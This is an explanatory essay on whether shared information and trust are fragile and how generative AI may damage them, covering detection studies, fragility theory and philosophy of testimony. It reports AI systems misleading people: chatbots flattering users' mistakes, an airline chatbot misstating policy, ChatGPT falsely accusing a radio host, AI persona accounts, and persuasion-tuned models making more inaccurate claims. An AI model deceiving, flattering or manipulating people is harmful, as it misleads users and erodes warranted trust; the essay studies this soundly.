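# Shared information, trust and AI: how fragile social institutions are, and what their failure would mean for civilisation

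## Shared information, trust and the argument from fragility

Most of what anyone knows about the world comes from other people, and in a large society most of those people are strangers. Since about 2018, a growing number of researchers have argued that generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request) could damage this exchange of information. Some of them think the damage could endanger whole societies.

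A woman who takes amlodipine for high blood pressure cannot tell by looking whether a tablet contains five milligrams of the drug or none. She depends on thousands of people, of whom she has met only her doctor and her pharmacist. Her doctor chose the drug by following a guideline, and the committee that wrote the guideline relied on trials run by other people. One of those trials, ALLHAT, enrolled more than 33,000 patients at over 600 clinics in North America and published its main results in 2002. Clinic staff recorded blood pressures, statisticians combined them, and the journal's referees judged the paper without meeting any of the patients. A regulator had examined the manufacturer's evidence and licensed the drug before the trial began, and inspectors still visit the factory and read its batch records. The pharmacist checks the prescription against a list of the woman's other medicines.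 If a batch makes people ill, doctors report it and the regulator recalls it.

Nearly every link in this chain is testimony, a claim that someone offers for others to believe on their word. She has good reason to believe it even though she knows almost nothing about the individuals, because anyone who lies at one link runs a fair risk that somebody at another will notice. This is possible because of epistemic infrastructure, the institutions, practices and tools that a society uses to produce, check, store and pass on knowledge. An institution is a lasting set of roles, rules and norms. Drug regulation is an institution, and the US Food and Drug Administration is one organisation within it. An organisation can continue after the institution has stopped working, as when an agency keeps its building, staff and name but its inspectors no longer inspect.

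Philosophers distinguish trust from reliance. We rely on something, such as a thermometer, when we act on the assumption that it will behave in a certain way. Trust adds an expectation about the other party's competence and good faith, which is why a breach of it feels like betrayal. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier used the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who told the time by his daily walk. If he had slept in, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. A patient who thinks the medicines regulator is corrupt may go on taking her tablets because she has no better option, so people's continued use of an institution is weak evidence that they trust it.

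Two kinds of trust matter for the argument. Generalised trust is the expectation that most people, including strangers, can be relied on. Institutional trust is the expectation that a given institution will do its job competently and honestly. Someone who thinks her neighbours are decent but her parliament is crooked has plenty of the first and little of the second. More trust is not always better, since a patient who trusts a negligent manufacturer is worse off than one who doubts it. The aim should therefore be to protect the match between whom people trust and who deserves it.

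### What generative AI can now produce

The patient's chain consists largely of documents, with some pictures and conversations, and generative AI can imitate all of these well enough that most people struggle to tell. Text is the clearest case. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and extracted 34 estimates of how often people correctly judged whether a human or an AI had made something. Only two of the 24 estimates for text were clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. Many of the text studies had fewer than 30 judges, so some of those results may reflect small samples more than human inability, but larger experiments point the same way. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants tried to spot AI-written self-descriptions and scored 50 to 52%. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments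 of news text from six families of language model and found that readers could not distinguish it from human writing. Talking with an AI doesn't make it much easier to identify. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe a test in which people mistook text from OpenAI's GPT-4o for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation.

Some people, however, can recognise AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* reports that people who use language models daily for their own writing identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. Ramos's review includes two admissions raters for a physical therapy course who caught AI-written personal statements 97% and 99% of the time. In a small study of chat partners, also covered by the review, participants were right 85% of the time if the experimenters had warned them that they might be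 talking to a machine, and 52% of the time if not. People seldom get such a warning in daily life.

The results for images are more mixed. Three of the seven estimates in Ramos's review were clearly better than chance, but accuracy varied widely between image generators. In one of the studies, 104 adults identified 63.7% of AI-made pictures overall but only 29% of those from a model called FLUX.1-dev.

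AI-generated voices are the easiest to detect, and all three of Ramos's estimates for them are above chance. But this offers limited reassurance about impersonation, which depends on a voice passing for a particular person's. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that in one experiment, listeners matched a cloned voice to the real speaker about 80% of the time, but when asked directly whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right about 60% of the time.

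In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) repeated a 2021 online game in which players hear a clip and judge whether it is real or fake. Accuracy on fakes hardly changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on genuine recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have grown more suspicious of authentic speech. Another explanation fits the results about as well. The new game used 138 speech systems, up from 13, and many of the newer ones are harder to detect, so players could keep catching fakes at a similar rate only by calling more real clips fake. The players were volunteers who sought out the game, so the size of the drop may not carry over to the public. Müller is also affiliated with Resemble AI, a company that sells synthetic voices.

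In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults 18 video clips of everyday scenes, half of them real and half made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. The participants were right 62.5% of the time. On average they had predicted their own score quite well, but they overestimated their rank relative to other people by about 13 percentile points. Those who were more certain than accurate were more willing to share the clips. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) found that 87 viewers were right 60% of the time, but only 43% of the time for clips that Veo 3 had made from a written description alone. They also recognised real footage of natural scenery only about 48% of the time. Both teams muted the clips. Bengio and colleagues note that fakes combining video, sound and text seem easier to detect than text or sound alone, so viewers might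 do better with the sound on. However, the generators in all these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since appeared whose fakes may be harder to detect.

Cost is harder to estimate than accuracy. Sarfraz and colleagues report that Lightricks's model LTX-Video makes five seconds of video in two seconds on one Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre chip. If the chip rents for an assumed three dollars an hour, the clip costs less than a fifth of a cent. But viewers caught the clips for which the researchers used LTX-Video more often than any others, at 79%. Bengio and colleagues add that getting content in front of people often costs more than making it.

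Checking information has not sped up as much as producing it. A language model can write a plausible report of a drug trial in minutes, but a referee still needs hours to find out whether the trial took place. This mismatch is central to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which argues that fact-checking, peer review and professional credentials are limited in speed and capacity in ways that generating text is not. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists an "epistemic flood" among the ways AI could disable institutions that were otherwise working.

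### Where the concern came from

Free software for swapping faces in video began to circulate in early 2018, and warnings soon followed. The fullest was *Deep Fakes*, by the American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, which circulated as a draft that year and appeared in the California Law Review in 2019. A deepfake is synthetic media (images, sound or video that AI has made or altered) that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Chesney and Citron worried about blackmail and about a forged speech on the eve of an election. They also saw that the existence of deepfakes would help liars dismiss genuine recordings as forgeries.

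These worries concerned particular false items. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues widened the question to the system that sorts true items from false ones. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, published by the Alan Turing Institute in London, is about epistemic security, a society's ability to fend off threats to the processes that produce, distribute and assess reliable information. The word security reflects the report's concern with crises, when collective action depends on reliable information. The team worked through invented crises in workshops to see where that action might fail. Forgery is only part of the threat the report describes. Hostile or merely careless people can interfere with decisions more easily than before. Abundant information leaves people less attention for each item, and close-knit groups form that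 reject whatever challenges them. New technology also makes it harder to judge a source.

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious statement of the argument so far. Its thirty authors include Seger and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its thesis is that AI endangers humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs, reason well and keep a healthy information environment, because AI is becoming part of how people think. It describes three mechanisms.

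The first mechanism is persuasion and manipulation. People can use AI to sway voters, radicalise the lonely or inflame a conflict, and a chatbot can also mislead without anyone intending it, for instance by flattering its user's mistakes. The second is cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a machine. People have long done this with calculators and maps, but Yang and colleagues argue that AI makes a qualitatively different kind of offloading possible and that human abilities may decline as a result. The third is feedback loops. People learn from AI output, AI systems train on what people and other AI systems write, and the range of ideas everyone draws on can narrow with each pass. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) gives a simple example in which an AI system reports a piece of news, other systems absorb and spread the report, and the sources that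 both people and machines treat as ground truth fill up with machine output.

Yang and colleagues argue that the three make each other worse. Someone who leaves the checking to an assistant is less able to notice when it is steering her, and a second opinion will not help much if most other sources echo the same assistant. This can happen without a deepfake or even a false statement. The concern has therefore changed since 2018, and the detection scores above bear on only part of it. Yang and colleagues also think AI could be an unprecedented means of improving how people form beliefs, but that this will not happen by default.

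### The argument in four premises

Behind these works lies a common line of reasoning, which few of them set out in full. It has four premises:

1. Large societies depend on shared information and on trust between people who do not know each other.
2. This shared information and trust are fragile.
3. AI is damaging them, or will damage them.
4. The damage could contribute to a catastrophe on the scale of a civilisation.

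The first premise generalises from the patient and her tablets. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause civilisational failure, says that societies need institutions and practices for establishing facts, communicating decisions, resolving disagreements and coordinating responses, much as they need roads and power lines. This version of the premise covers action as well as belief. For example, two towns that share a river have to agree on how high the water is before they can agree on what to do about it.

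The argument depends heavily on its second premise, which is the one writers most often leave vague. Roughly, a system is fragile if harm grows faster than the size of the shock. If shared information and trust are not fragile in this sense, AI could do them a fair amount of damage, and cause a fair amount of fraud, confusion and expense, without threatening civilisation.

Measurement could in principle settle the third premise's claim about the present, but not its forecast. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that many uses of AI together undermine shared knowledge, though no single use does. As checking takes more work, people may stop trying, and once they also distrust the checkers, fact-checks become less effective when they are most needed. If that is right, there may never be a single incident that demonstrates the harm, so the absence of one would be little reassurance and the claim is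 hard to test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers some help with testing, because it rejects the quantity of synthetic content as a sufficient measure of harm and considers the effects on coordination and response.

The word "contribute" in the fourth premise matters because hardly anyone supposes that distrust alone would bring down a civilisation, meaning cause a rapid, wide and lasting loss of the institutions that large populations depend on. The usual claim is that damaged trust is a risk factor, which makes a catastrophe more likely or worse without being one itself. If a regulator recalls a contaminated batch of the patient's tablets and half of those who hear the announcement take it for a hoax, their disbelief increases the harm that the contamination causes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* applies the same reasoning to pandemics, military crises, economic shocks and infrastructure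 failures. Yang and colleagues extend it to the dangers of AI itself, which a society with poor judgement would also handle poorly.

Some people go further and claim that lost agreement is itself a cause of catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a survey that puts questions to experts over several rounds) with 272 participants, includes the "loss of consensus reality" among its risks, and one comment in it treats diverging views of the world as a root of conflict, with deaths in the millions. This claim is much stronger than the fourth premise needs, and the comment offers more assertion than evidence for it.

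## What it means for a society to be fragile

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former options trader, calls something fragile if the harm to it grows faster than the size of the shock. This is stricter than the everyday sense of breaking easily, which is too loose to test the claim that shared information and trust are fragile, because almost any institution breaks if hit hard enough.

### Harm that grows faster than the shock

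Suppose harm equals the square of a shock's size. Ten shocks of size 1 then do 10 units of harm in total, while one shock of size 10 does 100. The total stress is the same, but it does ten times as much harm when it arrives all at once. Mathematicians call a curve that steepens like this convex. If harm were proportional to the size of the shock, ten small shocks would do as much harm as the large one.

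*Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (Taleb and Douady, 2012) gives the standard example of a fragile object, a coffee cup that survives thousands of small knocks but shatters in one fall. Taleb and Douady argue that if something breakable has lasted, large shocks must do it disproportionately more harm than small ones. Small shocks are so much more common (the Earth has about 8,000 tremors below magnitude 2 every day) that if each did harm in proportion to its size, their total would already have destroyed the object.

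This argument works less well for a society than for a cup, because a society can repair itself. A court, for example, may have recovered from each of a thousand minor scandals. If the argument does hold, nearly everything that has lasted is fragile to something, so a claim of fragility is useful only if it specifies the kind of shock and the range of sizes. Taleb and Douady apply their inequality only below the breaking point, because a harder blow does no further damage to a cup that is already in pieces.

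If harm is convex, uneven shocks do more of it than even ones with the same average. Taleb and West (2022), in *Working With Convex Responses*, use this to plan cancer treatment. They compare two equal doses of a drug with a high dose followed by a low one, where the total is the same. The comparison works for any kind of shock. If f(x) is the harm from a shock of size x, and λ is how far the uneven shocks lie above and below x, then

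F(x, λ) = [f(x + λ) + f(x − λ)] / 2 − f(x).

If harm equals the square of the shock, two shocks of size 5 do 25 units of harm each. A shock of 9 followed by a shock of 1 does an average of 41 units, so F, the difference, is 16. If F is positive, the system is fragile over that range, and if F is zero, harm is proportional to the shock. If F is negative, unevenness reduces the harm, and Taleb calls the system antifragile.

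An institution can be exposed or vulnerable without being fragile. It is exposed to a shock if the shock can reach it, as voice-cloning fraud can reach a tax office that answers calls from the public. It is vulnerable to a particular shock if that shock would harm it on arrival. A bank that accepts a customer's voice as proof of identity is vulnerable to cloned voices, but if each clone empties one account, the bank is not fragile to them, because the harm is proportional to the number of clones.

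Instability means that a small disturbance grows by itself. In an unstable truce, each side answers every violation with a slightly larger one, so a single stray shot can restart the war. A fragile truce, by contrast, might survive a hundred stray shots but end after one massacre. Resilience is the ability to keep or recover function after a shock. A town that lost its only newspaper and never got another had little resilience, whatever the size of the shock.

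### How systems become fragile

One common cause of fragility is the loss of redundancy, the spare capacity that takes over when a part fails. Suppose a town sends flood warnings by siren, radio and text message, and each channel fails one time in ten, independently of the others. All three fail together one time in a thousand. If the council scraps two channels to save money, warnings fail one time in ten. Nobody notices the difference on an ordinary day, so cutting spare capacity looks like a pure saving. With all three channels, the town could lose any two and still be warned, but after the cut, an ordinary shock that disables the remaining channel leaves it with no warning at all.

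Backups protect a system only if they fail independently. Three newspapers that each send a reporter provide more redundancy than three that print the same agency's story. David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* gives an example from 2011, when carmakers were buying metallic paint from several suppliers. All the suppliers got their pigment from one factory, which the Japanese tsunami shut down.

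Tight coupling, a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on industrial accidents, means that one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can intervene between them. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The agency denied the story within minutes, but US share prices had already fallen by about 1%. They recovered after the denial. People catch most errors before they spread if checks are faster than reactions, but otherwise one error can set off several more, and the harm starts to grow out of proportion to the original mistake.

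Coupling that runs in both directions can be worse. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled a power grid and a communication network in which every power station needs one particular computer to control it, and that computer needs electricity from the station. A failure then spreads in steps:

1. Some power stations fail at random, and the computers that depend on them go down.
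2. The loss of those computers breaks the communication network into pieces. The model treats every computer outside the largest piece as useless.
3. The power stations that relied on those computers shut down, which breaks up the grid and cuts off more computers.
4. The process repeats until a round causes no new failures.

Buldyrev and colleagues calculated the exact point at which two interdependent networks with random links collapse. If each node has k links on average, the pair survives only if at least 2.4554/k of the nodes survive the initial failure. With four links per node that is 61%, so a random loss of 39% destroys both networks. A single network of the same kind holds together until it has lost 75%, by the threshold in their 2009 draft. A single network also shrinks gradually, while the pair drops abruptly from 31% of its nodes still working together just before the threshold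 to almost none just after it. Hubs, the heavily connected nodes that protect a single network against random failures, make the pair more vulnerable because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

Buldyrev and colleagues illustrate the process with the Italian blackout of 28 September 2003. According to Scienceline's *Catastrophic cascades* (2011), the blackout began when a felled tree knocked out a power line from Switzerland, and it left 56 million people without electricity. The illustration uses the real locations of power stations and internet servers but assigns each server to the nearest station, so it shows how such a cascade could run and does not reconstruct the events of that night.

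Courts, newspapers and universities also depend on one another, though rarely in this all-or-nothing way. A reporter who loses one source can call another, and a judge who doubts an expert can appoint a second. The 39% figure has no bearing on trust. Two-way dependence might still make institutions fail together, but someone would have to show that it does for these institutions.

### Coping with common shocks and failing in rare ones

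A system that has withstood every past shock can still be fragile to a larger one. Engineers build bridges and nuclear plants to withstand stress up to a certain level, and Taleb and Douady point out that such systems are very sensitive to mistakes about how often stress will exceed that level. They formally define fragility in terms of this sensitivity, as how much the expected harm beyond a chosen threshold increases when shocks become more spread out.

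Suppose a fact-checking desk can examine 100 claims a day and receives 80 on average. If the daily numbers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 5, the desk will be overloaded about once in 86 years. If the standard deviation is 6.25, it will be overloaded about once in four years. The average is the same in both cases, and the desk copes on nearly every day, so a manager who judged it by last year's performance would probably not notice the difference.

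Manheim describes a similar pattern in computing, where engineers design systems to tolerate the faults they expect, then cut backups to the minimum those faults require. A long record of success is good evidence that a system can cope with shocks like those it has already faced, but not that it can cope with larger ones.

### The fragile world hypothesis

Manheim extends these ideas from single systems to civilisation. His fragile world hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will increase until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

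He starts with how technologies build on one another. If a system needs all its parts, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, a system with ten parts has about a 10% chance of failing that year and one with a hundred parts has a 63% chance. Farming once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and a farmer in trouble could often borrow from a neighbour. A modern farm may need satellites, chip factories and remote servers, and when a server fails, the neighbours lose it too. Companies have too little reason to prevent such failures. A firm can lose no more than its own existence, however much damage its failure does to others, so it spends less on safety than society would want.

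Manheim names several developments that would prove him wrong. New technology might favour robustness over efficiency in every critical sector. Resources might become so plentiful that spare capacity costs almost nothing, or engineers might learn to find hidden weaknesses before they cause failures.

Even if fragility does increase, collapse requires three other conditions. First, people must be unable to return to simpler systems. Manheim argues that this is often the case, because companies scrap old equipment and skills disappear when older workers leave. Second, failures must be rare enough for engineers to build well past the point of safety before anything goes wrong. He notes that serious software flaws can go unnoticed through many versions, by which time the last sound version may be obsolete. Third, failures must spread between systems or have a common cause. Outsourcing makes this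 more likely, since many firms end up with the same provider. When Salesforce, whose software many companies use to manage their customers, went offline in 2019, sales work briefly stopped across several industries.

All of this is plausible, but people recovered from the failures given as examples. Manheim also thinks the risk is probably not yet critical. His hypothesis gives no timescale, which makes its claim of near-certain collapse weaker than it sounds. A constant 0.1% chance of collapse each year adds up to 63% over a thousand years, even if fragility never increases. He does not estimate how fast the yearly chance is rising, which is what matters. The EA Forum's *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* describes a weaker version, which does not claim that collapse is inevitable but argues that it would still be a grave concern because rebuilding would be so difficult.

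The hypothesis is mainly about technical systems, so it offers little direct support for the claim that trust is fragile. Manheim considers people more robust than machines and expects them to compensate for technical failures by sharing information and making decisions locally. He worries that automation removes them from the process. If AI also made people less able to rely on one another's reports, it would weaken their ability to compensate in this way.

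Manheim wrote partly in response to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has drawn white balls (beneficial technologies) and grey ones (mixed or moderately harmful), but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would accept destruction even if they suffered greatly themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population,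 or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

In Manheim's version, an accumulation of white and grey balls from the urn can be enough to cause collapse, even without a black one. Bostrom considers much stronger policing and global governance as remedies. Governance might also help with fragility, but policing would not, because nobody has to intend any harm. Manheim wants research funders to favour technologies that add resilience. The two accounts partly overlap, since one of Bostrom's types of vulnerability involves many people who each do slight damage that adds up to devastation, and firms that each cut their spare capacity nearly fit it.

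### Does complexity make societies fragile?

Complexity can also add redundancy. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) tested this with more realistic models of a power grid, in which electricity reroutes itself according to physical laws and a control centre can use the communication network to relieve overloaded lines. They took a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes, knocked out 5% of them at random, and varied how many had a link to the communication network. More links made the grid sturdier, even when a power failure could also knock out communications. More links weakened the grid only in a version where generators shut down the moment their communication node failed, which Korkali and colleagues consider unrealistic. When they ran a model like the one Buldyrev and colleagues used, less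 coupling was always better, because links in that model only transmit failures.

*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) finds that some interdependence reduces cascades, but too much makes them worse. The number of connections is therefore not enough to judge whether a system is fragile. Fragility also depends on whether the links carry help as well as failure, and on whether each part can keep working for a while without the others. Manheim accepts that modern computer networks are not fragile, but he attributes this to deliberate design and would not expect it to arise by itself.

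Societies may also learn from small failures. In an earlier draft, *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (2018), Manheim responds that firms can build up a "complexity overhang". They fix so many small problems that failures become rare. Without failures to prompt an investigation, systems grow more complex, and the eventual failure is larger. Aviation is a counterexample. Aircraft have become more complex, yet crashes have become rarer, partly because airlines and regulators study near misses as well as accidents. The overhang argument applies especially poorly to false information, because everyday hoaxes and frauds give people constant practice. But that practice may help little against a kind of deception they have never met.

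Another objection is that people often call a system fragile only after it has collapsed, when the word explains nothing. Taleb and Douady answer that analysts can check beforehand whether losses accelerate as stress increases. Even an inaccurate ruler, they say, can show that a child is growing. *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks* (Schmieder, Kinda and colleagues, 2012), an International Monetary Fund working paper that Taleb co-wrote, adds this check to financial stress tests. Suppose a bank would lose $10 million if unemployment rose by two percentage points, $20 million if it rose by four and $60 million if it rose by six. The average of the smallest and largest losses is $35 million, well above the middle loss of $20 million, so losses are accelerating. The method can rank banks by fragility before any of them fails, but it cannot predict when a failure will come. It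 also needs reasonable estimates of losses at several levels of stress, and nobody has comparable figures for trust.

### Fragile or merely damaged

A fall in trust does not show that a society is fragile. Surveys may find that fewer people believe the news than ten years ago, but each additional falsehood may have done the same harm as the one before. Müller and Choong's finding that listeners have become worse at recognising genuine recordings has the same limitation, because it compares only two dates and so cannot show whether the harm from each addition is increasing. To test for fragility, researchers would need to measure the harm from small, medium and large shocks, or compare a series of equal shocks with a series of unequal ones.

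An experiment could test whether trust in video is fragile. Over ten weeks, two groups would watch the same number of fake videos mixed in with real ones. One group would see the fakes spread evenly, and the other would see nearly all of them in two of the weeks. If the second group ended up much less willing to believe genuine footage, its trust would be fragile over the range tested. If the groups ended up alike, the harm would be proportional to the number of fakes. The second group might even lose less trust, because the first fake speech by a politician is shocking but people may be bored by the time they see the fiftieth. Harm would then grow more slowly than the number of fakes seen in a week, which is the opposite of fragility.

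Researchers would also need to measure what people do, since trust can decline steadily while the activity that depends on it fails suddenly. If the share of residents who obey a genuine evacuation order falls from 95% to 85%, wardens may still have time to knock on the remaining doors, but at 50% they may not. The evacuation is then fragile to distrust, even if distrust grew only in proportion to the number of hoaxes. Researchers would need a separate test for hysteresis, which here would mean that people keep ignoring orders after the hoaxes stop.

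It would be unethical to test a court system or a national press with shocks large enough to break it, so evidence about the largest shocks has to come from how these institutions work. Researchers could trace how many apparently independent news reports come from one source, or time how long checks take on the busiest day of the year. They could also look for failures that spread from one institution to another and back, as when a discredited laboratory delays trials and those trials then discredit more laboratories. If backups turned out to be independent, checks kept up on the busiest days and failures stayed where they began, there would be little reason to call the institutions fragile, even if public trust in them had fallen a long way.

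## Trust in what others say

Everyone relies on strangers, much as the patient does for her blood-pressure tablets. In *Testimony* (1992), the philosopher C. A. J. Coady gave the example of a traveller in an unfamiliar city who takes other people's word for its name, its history and the streets on her map.

Experts also rely on what others tell them. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom had the skills or the time to run the whole experiment alone. If knowing something requires holding the evidence for it yourself, then nobody knows that the paper's result is true, not even its authors. Hardwig thought it more sensible to accept that people can know things on other people's authority. He also thought that a layperson is often more rational to defer to an expert than to work the matter out alone. But she still needs some account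 of when deferring is justified.

### Hume and Reid

David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that a listener needs evidence to trust what someone tells her. He thought people believe witnesses because they have found that witnesses' reports are usually true, and that their confidence should go no further than that experience supports. Philosophers call this view reductionism because it reduces the authority of testimony to ordinary evidence about how often a kind of report is true.

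Thomas Reid argued in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that human nature includes a tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe what others say, so a listener may believe what she hears until she has reason to doubt it. His best argument was that if trust came from experience, it would be weakest in the young and grow with age, but small children believe nearly everything and learn to doubt later.

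Coady sided with Reid, arguing that hardly anyone has compared testimony with the facts on the scale that Hume's view requires. Even the traveller who checks a stranger's directions against a map is relying on more testimony. Elizabeth Fricker took the other side in *Against Gullibility* (1994). She accepts that children have to begin with simple trust, but expects adults to watch each speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence.

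The two views permit much the same beliefs when the speakers are people, most of whom tell the truth most of the time, but they permit different beliefs if many speakers are machines.

A follower of Hume judges a report by the track record of the kind of speaker it comes from. If she cannot tell machines from people, and readers of text mostly cannot, she has to treat them as a single kind. Suppose people's reports are true 95% of the time, machines' reports are true 75% of the time, and half of what she reads comes from machines. A report then has an 85% chance of being true, and she should lower her confidence in everything she reads, including the half that people wrote. If machines' reports were true 99% of the time, she should raise it. Hume's view does not count against machines as such, but it assumes that past accuracy is a guide to the future. That assumption is less safe for chatbots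 than for people, whose habits change slowly, because an operator can change a chatbot's habits with one line of instructions.

Reid's default is harder to defend, because it rests on a truthfulness that he thought God had planted in human beings, and a language model has no such tendency unless its developer trains one into it. Tyler Burge's version, in *Content Preservation* (1993), does not depend on human nature. He argues that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, that rational sources tend towards truth, and that a listener may therefore accept the message unless she has stronger reasons not to. Generative AI weakens the first step, because a program can now produce intelligible text for any purpose its operator has. A defender of the default could count the suspicion that a machine wrote a message as one more reason for doubt, but if nearly every message from a stranger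 gives such a reason, the default seldom applies.

Some philosophers doubt that a machine's output is testimony. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* notes that they do not think AI systems have justified beliefs or intend to communicate in the way people do. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) take a strong version of this view in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that a language model repeatedly picks a likely next word, that the same process produces true and false sentences, and that the resulting fluency makes evaluating the answer seem unnecessary.

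*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* favours a less demanding standard, under which a system that reliably tracks the truth can give justified answers without understanding them. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, think accuracy is necessary but not enough. They also want the system to make its limits clear, let users inspect and contest the grounds for an answer, and take users' own knowledge seriously. A chatbot that gave a nurse the right drug dose but cited a source that didn't support it would fail their test.

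### What keeps speakers honest

Hume also gave reasons why human testimony is usually reliable, and one was that people feel shame when others catch them in a lie. They have more practical reasons too. A speaker who will deal with the same people again has something to lose, and gossip carries her reputation to people she has never met. Leaving conscience aside, honesty pays if

g < pL,

where g is the gain from a lie, p is the chance that others find out, and L is the value of the trust the speaker would then lose. A used-car dealer who hides a fault might gain £500. If the buyer has a 40% chance of discovering it, and the resulting talk would cost the dealer £5,000 in later sales, the lie costs him £2,000 on average. If he is leaving town next week, L is close to zero and only his conscience restrains him.

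*Artificial Influence* (2023) lists the lack of human reputational concerns among the reasons AI systems might be more persuasive than people. This applies more to some AI systems than to others. A well-known chatbot has a reputation that its developer wants to protect and users who return every day, while an AI-run social media account posing as a nurse in Leeds has neither. If other users expose the account, its operator can open another for almost nothing, and the software feels no shame. People have always been able to lie under false names, but a person used to have to write each message.

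*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, examines what happens when people can freely replace a name that has a bad reputation. Communities protect themselves by treating all newcomers with suspicion, which puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

Courts and tribunals have begun to decide who is liable when a chatbot says something false. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. In the US state of Georgia, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely stated that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. The court found for OpenAI in 2025, partly because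 ChatGPT had carried warnings about errors and the journalist who received the answer had not believed it.

A company can be held liable for what its chatbot tells customers, but when a general-purpose assistant makes a false statement, there may be no one to hold liable. Someone harmed by an anonymous bot must find out who runs it before they can hold anyone liable.

### How hard people are to fool

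Listeners also protect themselves from being misled. *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), by Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and five colleagues, argues that people have mental mechanisms for judging what others tell them. They judge the source by its competence and goodwill, and the content by how well it fits what they already believe. Such vigilance is compatible with trust. Pedestrians on a crowded pavement can trust one another not to collide because everyone is watching everyone else. The paper's argument is partly evolutionary. If listeners had generally lost more than they gained from communication, they would have stopped listening, and speakers would have had no reason to speak.

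Mercier went further in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that people are more inclined to reject true messages than to accept false ones, and that propaganda and political campaigns mostly fail to change minds. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's 2018 analysis of 49 field experiments on American election campaigns supports him. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. If people are this hard to persuade, even a large volume of AI-written lies might have very little effect.

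People's vigilance is limited, though. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 review of lie-detection experiments found that people told lies from truths 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, and that they tended to believe what they were told. Mercier accepts that people are bad at reading a liar's face, but he thinks they rely instead on what a speaker says and on the speaker's record. Neither is much help when the speaker is a stranger and the listener knows little about the subject.

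### Experiments on persuasion by AI

A chatbot that argues about politics is a stranger of this kind. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model trying to persuade them, then rated their agreement again. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion about nine points, compared with six for a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

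Tailoring arguments to each person, a method of AI persuasion that many people fear, added less than half a point. A tenfold increase in the computing power used in training added about 1.6 points. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence did more, raising the average effect to 10.6 points from 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. Training for persuasion also made models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues built a second model to predict which of several replies would persuade best. With its help, an open model small enough to run on a laptop did at least as well as a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

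The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81% of them accurate. However, the changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

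The false claims do not seem to be what persuades people. When the team told a Llama model to make up information, it produced more falsehoods but did not change more minds. A model that has to supply more facts may get some wrong because it runs out of true ones. The result is still awkward for Hume's listener, because the model's accuracy depends on an instruction she never sees.

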